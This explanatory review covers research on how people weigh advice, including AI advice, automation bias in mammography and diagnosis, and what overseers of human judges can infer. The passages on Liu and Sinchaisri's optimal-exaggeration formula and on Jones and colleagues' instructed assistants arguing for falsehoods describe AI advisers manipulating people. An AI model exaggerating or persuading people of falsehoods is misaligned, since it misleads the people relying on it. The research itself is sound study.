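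Moving halfway towards the advice is best only if judge and adviser are about equally accurate. If their errors are independent and neither has a consistent bias, the best weight on the advice is r/(1 + r), where r is the variance of the judge's errors divided by the variance of the adviser's. If they are equally accurate, r is 1 and the best weight is 0.5. If an AI adviser's errors are typically half as large as the judge's, r is 4 and the best weight is 0.8, so a judge who moves only halfway gives the advice too little weight.

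### What an average weight conceals

An average weight of 0.4 can come from a mix of judges who keep their first estimate, adopt the advice or compromise between the two, so the typical judge may not move 40 percent of the way. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these three responses in more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied a lot between studies and between people, and in some studies judges kept their first estimate more often than they compromised.

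An overseer who knows only the average weight that raters give to advice can't predict how many of their verdicts will change. Suppose 100 raters each put the chance that a sentence is accurate at 80 percent, and a fact-checker puts it at 10 percent. If every rater moves 40 percent of the way toward the fact-checker's estimate, they all end up at 52 percent and no verdict changes. If 40 raters adopt the fact-checker's estimate and 60 ignore it, the average weight is the same, but 40 verdicts change.

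Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, propose that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to change their answer. They recruited over 1,100 people for tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. In each task, all the advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, but some people were told it came from an AI and others that it came from humans. The label affected how often people changed their answers, but had little effect on the size of the changes. People changed their answers more often with the AI label when dating paintings, and more often with the human label when judging sarcasm, which most of them thought humans were better at. On the paintings, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label and 7.1 with the human one.

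### Whether favoring one's own view is a mistake

Egocentric discounting is psychologists' term for the habit of giving one's own estimate more weight than the advice, and many of them consider it an error. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviewed experiments on how people use what they can learn from others. It found 45 studies in which people used too little of this information and four in which they used too much.

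Jaquiery defends the habit of favoring one's own estimate over advice in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter. Participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but outside the lab, trusting too easily can do serious harm. Some advisers mislead, and others mean well but give the question less thought than the person who has to live with the decision. Confidence is also hard to compare, since one person's "fairly sure" may be another's "certain". In an earlier chapter, *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery simulated evolving populations under each of these three conditions to illustrate how the habit could evolve as a sensible default.

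Jaquiery also tested whether people adjust their caution. Seventeen participants estimated dates with help from two advisers. A computer generated both advisers' advice in the same way, but Jaquiery told participants that one adviser would always do its best and that the other might sometimes steer them away from the right answer. Participants rated the honesty of each piece of advice before deciding. Even when they rated the advice as honest, they gave it less weight if it came from the suspect adviser (0.48) than if it came from the trusted one (0.67). In a second experiment, with 46 people and two groups of advisers, the weights were 0.44 for suspect advisers and 0.55 for trusted ones.

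These results show that people respond sensibly to a warning about an adviser, although the warning was false and their caution gained them nothing. The results don't establish that people usually discount advice by the right amount when they haven't been warned, and Jaquiery calls that part of the argument speculation.

The cause of the habit is also in dispute. On one account, people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Jaquiery cites an experiment by Soll and Mannes (2011) that counts against this. On some questions, Soll and Mannes secretly swapped the labels, so that participants saw the adviser's estimate as their own first estimate and their own estimate as the advice. Participants then favored the estimate labelled as theirs. If they had been relying on their reasons, they should still have favored their real estimate under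 either label.

For an overseer, Jaquiery's defence of discounting advice is strongest when nobody knows how good the adviser is, because caution then substitutes for a track record. Once the overseer has measured how often the adviser is right when it contradicts the judges, discounting its advice out of habit means ignoring that information. The label experiment also suggests that when judges keep their unaided verdict despite contrary advice, they may do so only because it is their own.

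### Judges who form no opinion first

If people cling to a first opinion, they might use advice better without forming one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. Half gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The other half saw six people's estimates before giving their own, but knew each food only by a letter, such as "D".

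The students who didn't know the food were more accurate, missing by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for those who did. The informed students left their first estimate unchanged 52.5 percent of the time and so wasted much of the advice. Although they had six opinions available, including their own, the informed students did only about as well as a simple average of two randomly chosen opinions, which missed by 74. The average of all six missed by 55, which was better than either group. The students who didn't know the food were also less confident, at 47 percent compared with 56 percent.

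This result counts against always asking for an unaided verdict first, but skipping that step may not fix the problem. In a second study, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel told one group the name of the food but didn't ask for a first estimate, and these students still missed by 76 calories. People who know what they are judging seem to form an opinion even when nobody asks for one.

The order in which students received information did affect their accuracy. In a third study, students estimated calories from the advice alone, then learned the name of the food and could revise. They changed about 80 percent of their answers but were still off by only 66 calories, compared with 78 for students who knew the food from the start. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44 to 60 percent without making them more accurate. An overseer could use the same order by showing judges the advice before the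 case, but would then have no unaided verdict from the same person to compare with the aided one.

The method suits some questions much better than others. The students had several advisers, who were about as knowledgeable as they were and had answered separately. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that a judge with more expertise may be right to favor their own view. A judge who sees one AI system's verdict and nothing of the case can only copy the verdict, and so adds nothing.

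### Several advisers at once

People can now check one AI system's advice against another's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants in a university course play a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of grant applications. The advice appeared to come from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, although the researchers had set all the numbers beforehand. When participants saw only one source, the fitted weight on its advice was 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for each of the others.

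Those figures are weak evidence that people prefer an employer's AI. The margins of error overlap widely, and each source came with different forecasting tasks. The order also reverses if the weight is calculated by averaging each participant's own weights, which gives 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The first method gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first estimate. Two papers could therefore report weights of 0.65 and 0.38 for the same behavior.

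When both AI systems gave advice, participants put a weight of 0.35 on their own forecast, 0.37 on the city's AI and 0.28 on the personal one. They had given their own forecast the same weight when only the city's AI advised them, so the weight on the second AI seems to have come mostly from the first. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight.

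Liu and Sinchaisri also work out how an adviser should respond if it knows that judges discount its advice. Suppose the adviser's target for the judge's final estimate is r, the judge starts at μ₀, and the judge gives the advice a times as much weight as the starting estimate. With no other adviser involved, the best advice is r + (r − μ₀)/a. For example, if the judge starts at 100 and weighs both numbers equally, an adviser aiming for 80 should say 60, because the average of 100 and 60 is 80. An adviser that expects to be discounted therefore has a reason to exaggerate. If judges move only halfway toward the advice, an overseer should not assume that they resisted the adviser, because it may have exaggerated to bring them to that point.

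*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested how panels of one, three and five AI advisers affected people's yes/no predictions about others' incomes, reoffending and interest in a second date. Each adviser was right on 70 percent of the cases. In two of the three tasks, people's final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one, for example 73.7 percent against 70.6 on incomes. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one, and when the five split three to two, consulting them didn't make people more accurate.

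Participants were much more likely to follow a panel of three advisers when it was unanimous. On incomes, when the panel was wrong and the participant's first answer was right, participants kept their answer 60 percent of the time if the panel was split but only 21 percent if it was unanimous. The figures were 75 and 42 percent for reoffending, and 65 and 32 percent for dating. Unanimous panels also persuaded more people who had started out wrong, but people were no better at telling when to follow them. On incomes, they switched to a unanimous panel's answer 90 percent of the time when it was right and 79 percent when it was wrong. On the other two tasks, they switched slightly more often when it was wrong.

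If three advisers were each right 70 percent of the time and made independent errors, a unanimous answer would be right 93 percent of the time. The advisers in this experiment were small statistical models built from the same 500 training cases, so they probably shared many errors. It would help an overseer to check how often three AI systems are wrong together before treating their matching answers as three independent opinions.

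### Conversations with an assistant that is often wrong

Most advisers in these experiments give a number or a short explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues instead let participants talk to the adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

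In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the participant's first answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong and every changed verdict was harmful. "Helpful" in the third experiment describes only the assistant's earlier record. The table gives the share of participants who ended up with the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

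| Experiment | Feedback | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: unsure participants | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: confident, correct participants | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: confident, correct participants | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it. In the last row, the unhelpful assistant's lead of 48 percent to 38 is small enough to be chance. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused the drop in reliance, because the researchers randomly assigned which of the 420 students received it.

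Feedback also made participants easier to mislead, because it taught them to trust an assistant that later gave bad advice. After four pieces of good advice, two thirds of them gave up a correct answer that they had held with high confidence when the assistant disagreed. Feedback can expose an adviser that is usually wrong, but it offers little protection against one that is right until an important case arises.

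Jones and colleagues estimated the noise floor from confidence alone rather than measuring it. They assumed that someone who is c percent confident switches by chance (100 − c)/2 percent of the time. The estimate is about 40 percent in the first experiment, so chance could account for much of the unhelpful assistant's 61 percent. In the third experiment, the estimate is only about 3 percent.

In a fourth experiment, American adults recruited online received advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Even in the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a human adviser. By the last conversation, the rate for the AI was 90 percent if its record was helpful and 55 percent if it was mixed. For human advisers the rates were 51 and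 45 percent, so a good record hardly helped them. One possible reason is that people arguing for a right answer they didn't understand often explained it badly.

### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Persuasive advisers are less of a worry for overseers if right answers are easier to defend than wrong ones. When Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record couldn't distort the comparison, the AI persuaded 81 percent of people when it argued for the truth and 71 percent when it argued for a falsehood. This advantage was larger for more confident people. Using a statistical model, they estimate that people with a confidence of 50 have an 83 percent chance of switching to a right answer and an 82 percent chance of switching to a wrong one. At a confidence of 90, the chances are 77 and 60 percent.

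Confident people may know enough to notice a false argument, but only if they are given the argument. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a line stating the assistant's answer. These hints changed fewer minds than conversations did, and correct hints had no advantage over wrong ones. The advantage of correct answers in conversations may also come partly from assistants conceding when they argued for wrong ones. GPT-4.5, the older model in the first three experiments, sometimes conceded when it had to defend a false answer, whereas GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. Excluding the few concessions left the overall advantage just short of statistical significance, but the effect of confidence remained.

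Participants who resisted false claims did not become warier of the assistant that made them. In the two experiments without feedback, people were harder to persuade of falsehoods during the first four conversations, but on the fifth question the unhelpful assistant was as persuasive as the helpful one. Even participants who received feedback could follow an assistant they thought poorly of. In the first experiment, 61 percent of them accepted the unhelpful assistant's last answer, and as a group they then rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or followed instructions to mislead them. Overseers shouldn't judge an adviser's quality by whether the people it advises complain.

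Real advisers may be less persuasive than those in the laboratory. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, chose questions that people often get wrong, and had the assistant oppose every participant on the last question. Most of the participants were students at one university, and the researchers measured their opinions immediately. People with more at stake might check the assistant's claims or learn to distrust it over months of use.

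Still, a changed verdict can reveal little about whether the advice was right. Suppose an adviser is right in half of the cases where it contradicts the judge. Under the switching rates from Jones and colleagues' model, a judge who had a confidence of 50 and switched to the advice would be right 50 percent of the time, no better than the adviser's own record. With an initial confidence of 90, a judge who switched would be right 56 percent of the time. Recording the judge's confidence along with the unaided verdict would therefore be useful, but high confidence isn't a good enough reason to restore that verdict, because 45 percent of the first answers that participants gave with a confidence of at least 90 were wrong.

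## Experiments that plant errors in the machine's advice

A good machine adviser is seldom wrong. If it errs on 5 percent of cases, a person who judges 60 cases will see about three errors, too few to show how often that person accepts bad advice. Researchers therefore write wrong advice themselves or include an unusually large number of cases on which a real machine failed. Because they know beforehand which advice is wrong, they can count how often people give the same wrong answer as the machine.

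An experimenter who writes the errors can also give some participants correct advice on a case and others wrong advice on the same case. Any difference between the two groups' judgments then can't come from the difficulty of the case.

The harm from wrong advice still depends on how well people would have done with no advice. Suppose they judge 80 of 100 cases correctly with right advice and 20 with wrong advice. If they would have judged 50 correctly alone, wrong advice reduced their correct answers by 30, and the other 30 in the gap came from the help that right advice gave. If they would have judged 75 correctly alone, wrong advice reduced their correct answers by 55. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases by comparing only right advice with wrong advice.

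### Missing what the machine missed

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave one group in a simulated flight task a computer aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, while another group worked without it. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the group without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of them with the aid, and those who relied on the flight instruments alone had a much higher response rate.

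Researchers in this area distinguish omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation.

People also miss events when they work without a machine, so a count of omission errors is hard to interpret without comparing the same events with and without the aid. *Automation*, a report from the same research group, makes that comparison and attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to general complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Commission errors are harder to compare because people working alone have no wrong recommendation to follow, so the researcher has to find out how often people would make the same mistake unprompted.

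*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines omission errors among professionals who read breast X-rays. The software printed prompts on areas that might contain cancer. An earlier British trial had found that the prompts had no significant effect on readers' average performance, although the same reader made a different decision on the same case with and without prompts about 28 percent of the time. Only about 16 of the trial's 180 cases were cancers the software had missed. Alberdi and colleagues therefore selected 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, so that the software had failed on 20. It had placed no prompts on nine of these and had placed prompts only in the wrong areas on the other 11. The software had made these errors itself, but they were much more frequent in this set than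 usual.

Twenty readers who saw the prompts recommended further tests for only 52 percent of the cancers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they showed the same cases without prompts to 19 other readers, who caught 68 percent. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Type of case | Readers with prompts | Readers without prompts |
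|---|---|---|
| Cancer, prompt in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with prompts | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no prompts | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software missed 79 percent of the cancers it left unmarked, but readers without it missed 54 percent of the same cancers, so the first figure alone overstates the software's harm. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those, readers missed 67 percent of the unmarked cancers with the software and 46 percent without it.

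The 25-point difference on unmarked cancers may not be entirely due to the software either. Alberdi and colleagues recruited the readers who had no prompts after those who did, so they could not assign readers to the two conditions at random. Readers with prompts recommended further tests less often for every type of case, including cancers that the software had marked correctly. Perhaps they were more reluctant to recommend tests to begin with. But the gap was much wider on the unmarked cancers than on the correctly marked ones, which is hard to explain without the software.

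Readers may have searched an unmarked X-ray less carefully. They may also have noticed something suspicious and taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this could be quite rational. The software placed about two prompts on the average case, most of them false alarms, so an X-ray without any was informative. The readers had learned in the earlier trial that the software missed few cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds of them. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

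*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a similar result from a later eye-tracking study, in which the same ten readers worked with and without the AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without it to 39 percent with it.

### Following what the machine wrongly said

Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors in an experiment published in 2023, which Sánchez also describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

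Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still left even the very experienced radiologists with incorrect ratings more than half the time.

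The figures of about 80 percent are for cases with correct suggestions, so the fall from 80 to 20 percent combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. It doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Physicians also defer to advice they believe is human. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

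Language models can give reasons with their answers, which might make their errors easier to spot or easier to believe. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside conventional references. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

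Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 20. Participants' preferred diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with the errors.

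If these percentages cover all six cases, and the errors did not lower accuracy on the three unaltered ones, the preferred diagnosis was correct about 29 percentage points less often on the altered cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably larger.

Every physician in this trial had access to AI advice, so some of the gap may again come from losing the help of correct advice rather than from being misled by the errors. Sánchez concludes that training did not prevent the harm, but that the trial can't show whether training reduced it, because every physician had taken the course.

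In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the advice makes a difference. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and to choose the provision of German law that each post broke. Everyone saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. One group of 150 had no help. A second saw a single highlighted provision with a short reason. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. Everyone with help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

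When the advice was wrong, 46 percent of people given a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74 percent of those who saw arguments for and against. When the advice was right, the figures were 87 and 82 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who saw the arguments also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision instead of 204.

On the post with wrong advice, the researchers' arguments for and against gave the strongest support to the incorrect provision, and their arguments about the others were often weak or placeholders. So the gain probably didn't come from better evidence for the right answer. It more likely came from people having to make the final choice themselves.

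Plausible errors did the most damage, for example when the advice named incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred. Legally irrelevant suggestions did the least damage, and the arguments added the least in those cases.

Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two groups that had help. They included the unaided group when comparing the quality of the written reasons people gave for their reports, and found no reliable difference among the three groups. So although 74 percent is much better than 46, people might have been more accurate without help.

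### Making the machine's mistake without seeing it

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, included the missing comparison. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a language model, which played patients based on difficult cases. A separate AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. A random draw decided whether the doctor could see the suggestions, but the researchers recorded them either way. They planted no errors, so every wrong suggestion was the assistant's own.

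When doctors could see the assistant's suggestions, it suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them, or 56.9 percent. When the suggestions were hidden, the assistant was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 19, or 40.4 percent. The first figure alone would therefore overstate over-reliance, since doctors often made the same error without seeing the suggestion. Doctor and assistant heard the same conversation, and symptoms that resemble those of another disease can mislead both.

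If the doctors who saw the 51 wrong suggestions would have matched 40.4 percent of them without seeing them, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway. Seeing the suggestion would then explain only about eight matches, and some of those may have replaced a different wrong diagnosis without lowering accuracy. Most of the matches an observer might have counted as deference therefore seem to be errors the doctors would have made on their own.

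After adjustment, the difference between visible and hidden suggestions was 17 points (95 percent confidence interval −3 to +37), which was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The trial's results are compatible with no influence or a very large one, so neither they nor the 56.9 percent figure can prove whether doctors resist bad suggestions.

The doctors also agreed with right suggestions more often when they could see them. They matched a right suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations when it was visible (82 percent) and in 47 of 73 when it was hidden (64 percent). The increase is about the same size as the one for wrong suggestions. On balance, the assistant seems to have helped. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant and 65 percent without it, though the improvement in first diagnoses, from 51 to 56 percent, could be chance.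 The comparison somewhat favors the assistant because the doctors could not look anything up, which they might do in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Whether warnings help

The machine's influence is much easier to establish on a task where people rarely make the same mistake on their own. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify images of invented tissue samples. A sample was positive or negative for an invented disease depending on whether it had more dark or light cells, and participants had to pass a practice round first. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples, 50 correctly. The ten it mislabelled all had the same mix of colors, with only slightly more cells of one color than the other.

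In their third experiment, people working without the AI misclassified 4 percent of the samples on which it was wrong. People who saw its labels, with no warning, misclassified 35 percent, so almost all of their agreement with the AI's errors must have come from seeing them. The AI did help with another mix of colors that people found harder on their own, but over all 60 samples, people made about twice as many errors with it as without it.

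The experiments tested whether a warning reduces these errors. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80 percent were correct. In the other two, the warning said that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased. The table gives the errors participants made when they could see the AI's labels and the AI was wrong.

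| Experiment | Warning | Errors with the warning | Errors with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 1: 175 students | "80% correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 2: 198 people online | General | 17% | 30% |
| 3: 243 people online | General | 32% | 35% |

"20% wrong" and "80% correct" give the same information, but only "20% wrong" produced a statistically clear improvement over no warning, and only in the second half of the samples. The same general warning worked well in the second experiment but had no detectable effect in the third, where people who had read it still made eight times as many of these errors as people without the AI. An overseer who adds a similar sentence to a screen therefore can't rely on it to work.

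Ignorance of the AI's error rate doesn't seem to be the main problem. In the first experiment, the students who received no information estimated afterwards that 22 percent of the AI's labels were wrong. This was closer to the true figure of 17 percent than either informed group's estimate, yet these students followed the wrong labels most often. Students could tell which labels were wrong only if they kept looking at the cells on the screen, because an error rate describes the labels as a whole.

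Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and gave everyone 25 more samples. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24 percent of the samples with the troublesome mix of colors, compared with 6 percent for people who had never used it. Those who had read the warning misclassified 15 percent, which was not significantly different from 6 percent. A judge who sees no advice on a case may still repeat mistakes learned from the AI on earlier cases, so the best person to give an unaided verdict as a check may be someone who has not worked with that AI.

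### Planted errors and real ones

Much of the medical evidence comes from artificial conditions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals working with AI. The researchers controlled the advice in 12 of them, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Only 13 separated the results by whether the advice was right.

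Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in the advice on 12 of 40 mammograms, Qazi and colleagues on three of six cases, and Sekwenz and colleagues on one of two illegal posts. These rates are far higher than an overseer would tolerate in a working system. Frequent errors may make people suspicious of the advice. If so, they would follow wrong advice even more readily when errors are rare. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers adjust to how many cancers they expect the software to miss.

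The AI's error rate also determines which form of advice is better. In the content-reporting experiment, showing arguments for and against instead of a single suggestion raised correct reports by 28 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by about 5 when it was right. If people responded the same way at other error rates, the arguments would produce more correct reports only if the AI were wrong more than about 14 percent of the time. With a more accurate AI, the single suggestion would do better on average, even though people would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

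The mix of cases also matters. Half of the cases in the mammography study were cancers, but in screening nearly all X-rays show no cancer. Suppose the software leaves 10,000 X-rays unmarked and 20 of them show cancer. At the rates in the table, readers with the software would catch about 4 of the cancers instead of the 9 they would catch without it, but would call back about 600 healthy women instead of 1,200. Their overall accuracy would rise even though they missed more cancers. An overseer has to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more cancer, which can't be determined from the share of right decisions in a test set.

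Planted errors probably also differ in kind from real ones. A researcher can plant an error by altering the machine's advice on a case it got right. Real errors tend to fall on cases that are hard for the machine, and the consultation trial suggests that these are often hard for people too. People would more often get such cases wrong even without the advice, so planted errors may exaggerate the harm. But people are also less able to recognize a bad suggestion when they are unsure, so they may accept real errors more often than planted ones. These experiments can't determine which effect is larger.

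An overseer could avoid these problems by copying the consultation trial in daily work. The overseer would run the adviser on every case, hide its output on a random share of them, and later establish the right answers. The errors would then be real and as frequent as they are in practice, and the overseer would have unaided judgments to compare against. But it would take about 140 wrong suggestions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Madrid. If the adviser is wrong 5 percent of the time, that means checking the answers to about 5,600 cases.

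## Studies in which the same people judge with and without the machine

In the British mammography trial that Alberdi and colleagues built on, readers often made different decisions about the same case with and without the computer's prompts, but their average performance was almost the same. Either the prompts had no effect and the readers were inconsistent from one reading to the next, or the prompts improved some decisions and worsened others.

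### An average effect near zero

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial's data to look for the second possibility. Fifty professionals had each read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with prompts and once without, in random order. The researchers examined how the prompts affected a reader's chance of recalling the 60 women with cancer for further tests.

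They expected this to depend on both the cancer and the reader. They measured a cancer's difficulty, d, as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They measured a reader's ability, s, as the share of cancers the reader recalled without prompts minus the share of healthy women recalled. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

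The researchers then fitted two logistic regressions, which are models that estimate the probability of a yes/no outcome. One estimated the chance of recall without prompts for each combination of d and s, and the other the chance with prompts. The effect of the prompts is the difference:

effect(d, s) = P(recall with prompts) − P(recall without prompts)

Each model started as a single constant, and a stepwise procedure added powers and products of d and s, keeping a term only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty for complexity. Both final models contained products of d and s, so the effect of a cancer's difficulty depended on the reader's ability. For a reader with an ability of 0.51 and a cancer that 28 percent of readers missed, the estimated chance of recall rose from 66 percent without prompts to 75 percent with them. For the most able reader and a cancer that half of the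 readers missed, the chance fell from 74 to 51 percent.

Povyakalo and colleagues used these estimates to divide the readers into the six most able and the other 44, and the cancers into 45 easier ones and 15 difficult ones that at least half of the readers had missed. When they checked the original decisions, the 44 readers had caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with prompts than without (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most able readers had caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult cancers with prompts (3.4 to 25.7), a fall from about 40 percent to 26 percent.

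In percentage points, the loss is nine times the gain, but it affects far fewer readings. The 44 readers' readings of the 45 easier cancers make up 1,980 of the trial's 3,000 cancer readings, so a gain of 1.6 points is about 32 more detections. The six readers' readings of the 15 difficult cancers make up only 90, so a loss of 14.5 points is 13 fewer detections. Together, they raise the overall detection rate by less than one point. An overseer who saw only the average might have concluded that the readers were ignoring the prompts.

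The harm to the best readers is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were largest. They also picked the six readers by their unaided scores, which probably included some luck, and lucky readers tend to do worse the next time with or without a computer. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because ability scores and the share of cancers caught were not significantly correlated. But the six readers did not catch significantly more of the difficult cancers (40 percent) than the other readers did (29 percent). If their true rate was also 29 percent, most of their fall to 26 percent would have happened without the computer. Scoring ability on a separate set of cases, as Martin does for radiologists, would avoid this problem.

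It is also unclear why the best readers would have found fewer cancers with the computer's help. If they took a missing prompt as reassurance, the drop should appear mainly among cancers the computer failed to mark. But when the researchers split the cancers by whether the prompts were right, they found no significant effect in either set. The computer correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that people found easier, but only 4 of the 15 they found difficult.

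### Cancers the computer did not mark

An American study by Stephen Taplin and colleagues, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in December 2006, found a clearer effect of missing marks. They sampled from more than 56,000 screening mammograms instead of selecting cancers they knew to be visible, according to Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006). Nineteen radiologists each read 341 mammograms with and without a computer aid, in sessions six months apart.

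Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports how often radiologists caught cancers that were diagnosed within a year of the mammogram. Overall, they caught 63.2 percent without the computer aid and 62 percent with it. Among cancers the computer had marked, they caught 82.7 percent without the aid and 83.1 percent with it. Among those it had not marked, they caught 37.4 percent without the aid and 30.1 percent with it, or about a fifth fewer.

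The radiologists also cleared more healthy women with the aid, 75 percent instead of 72. They didn't miss more of the marked cancers, as they should have if they had only become more reluctant to recall anyone. Because the same people read in both conditions, differences between groups of readers can't explain the result, though they might explain the one in the study by Alberdi and colleagues. Taplin thought that radiologists might be deferring to the computer, although its developers told them not to. Radiologists normally read the film first and look at the marks afterwards. If they used the marks only to add suspicious areas, the aid could not make them miss cancers they would have found without it.

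In the eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, detection of cancers the AI had missed fell much further. The same ten readers did better on healthy women for whom the AI had raised a false alarm. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, published by AuntMinnie, reports that they correctly cleared 39 percent of these women with the AI and 21 percent without it. The AI gave each suspicious area a score out of 100, and on one healthy woman's X-ray it marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on this X-ray when they read it alone, and only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, so advice that researchers classify as wrong can still push people towards the right verdict.

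The readers always worked alone first and with the AI six weeks later. If they recalled fewer women in the second round for a reason other than the AI, that would explain part of both changes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also reports that the readers were experienced with mammograms but new to AI.

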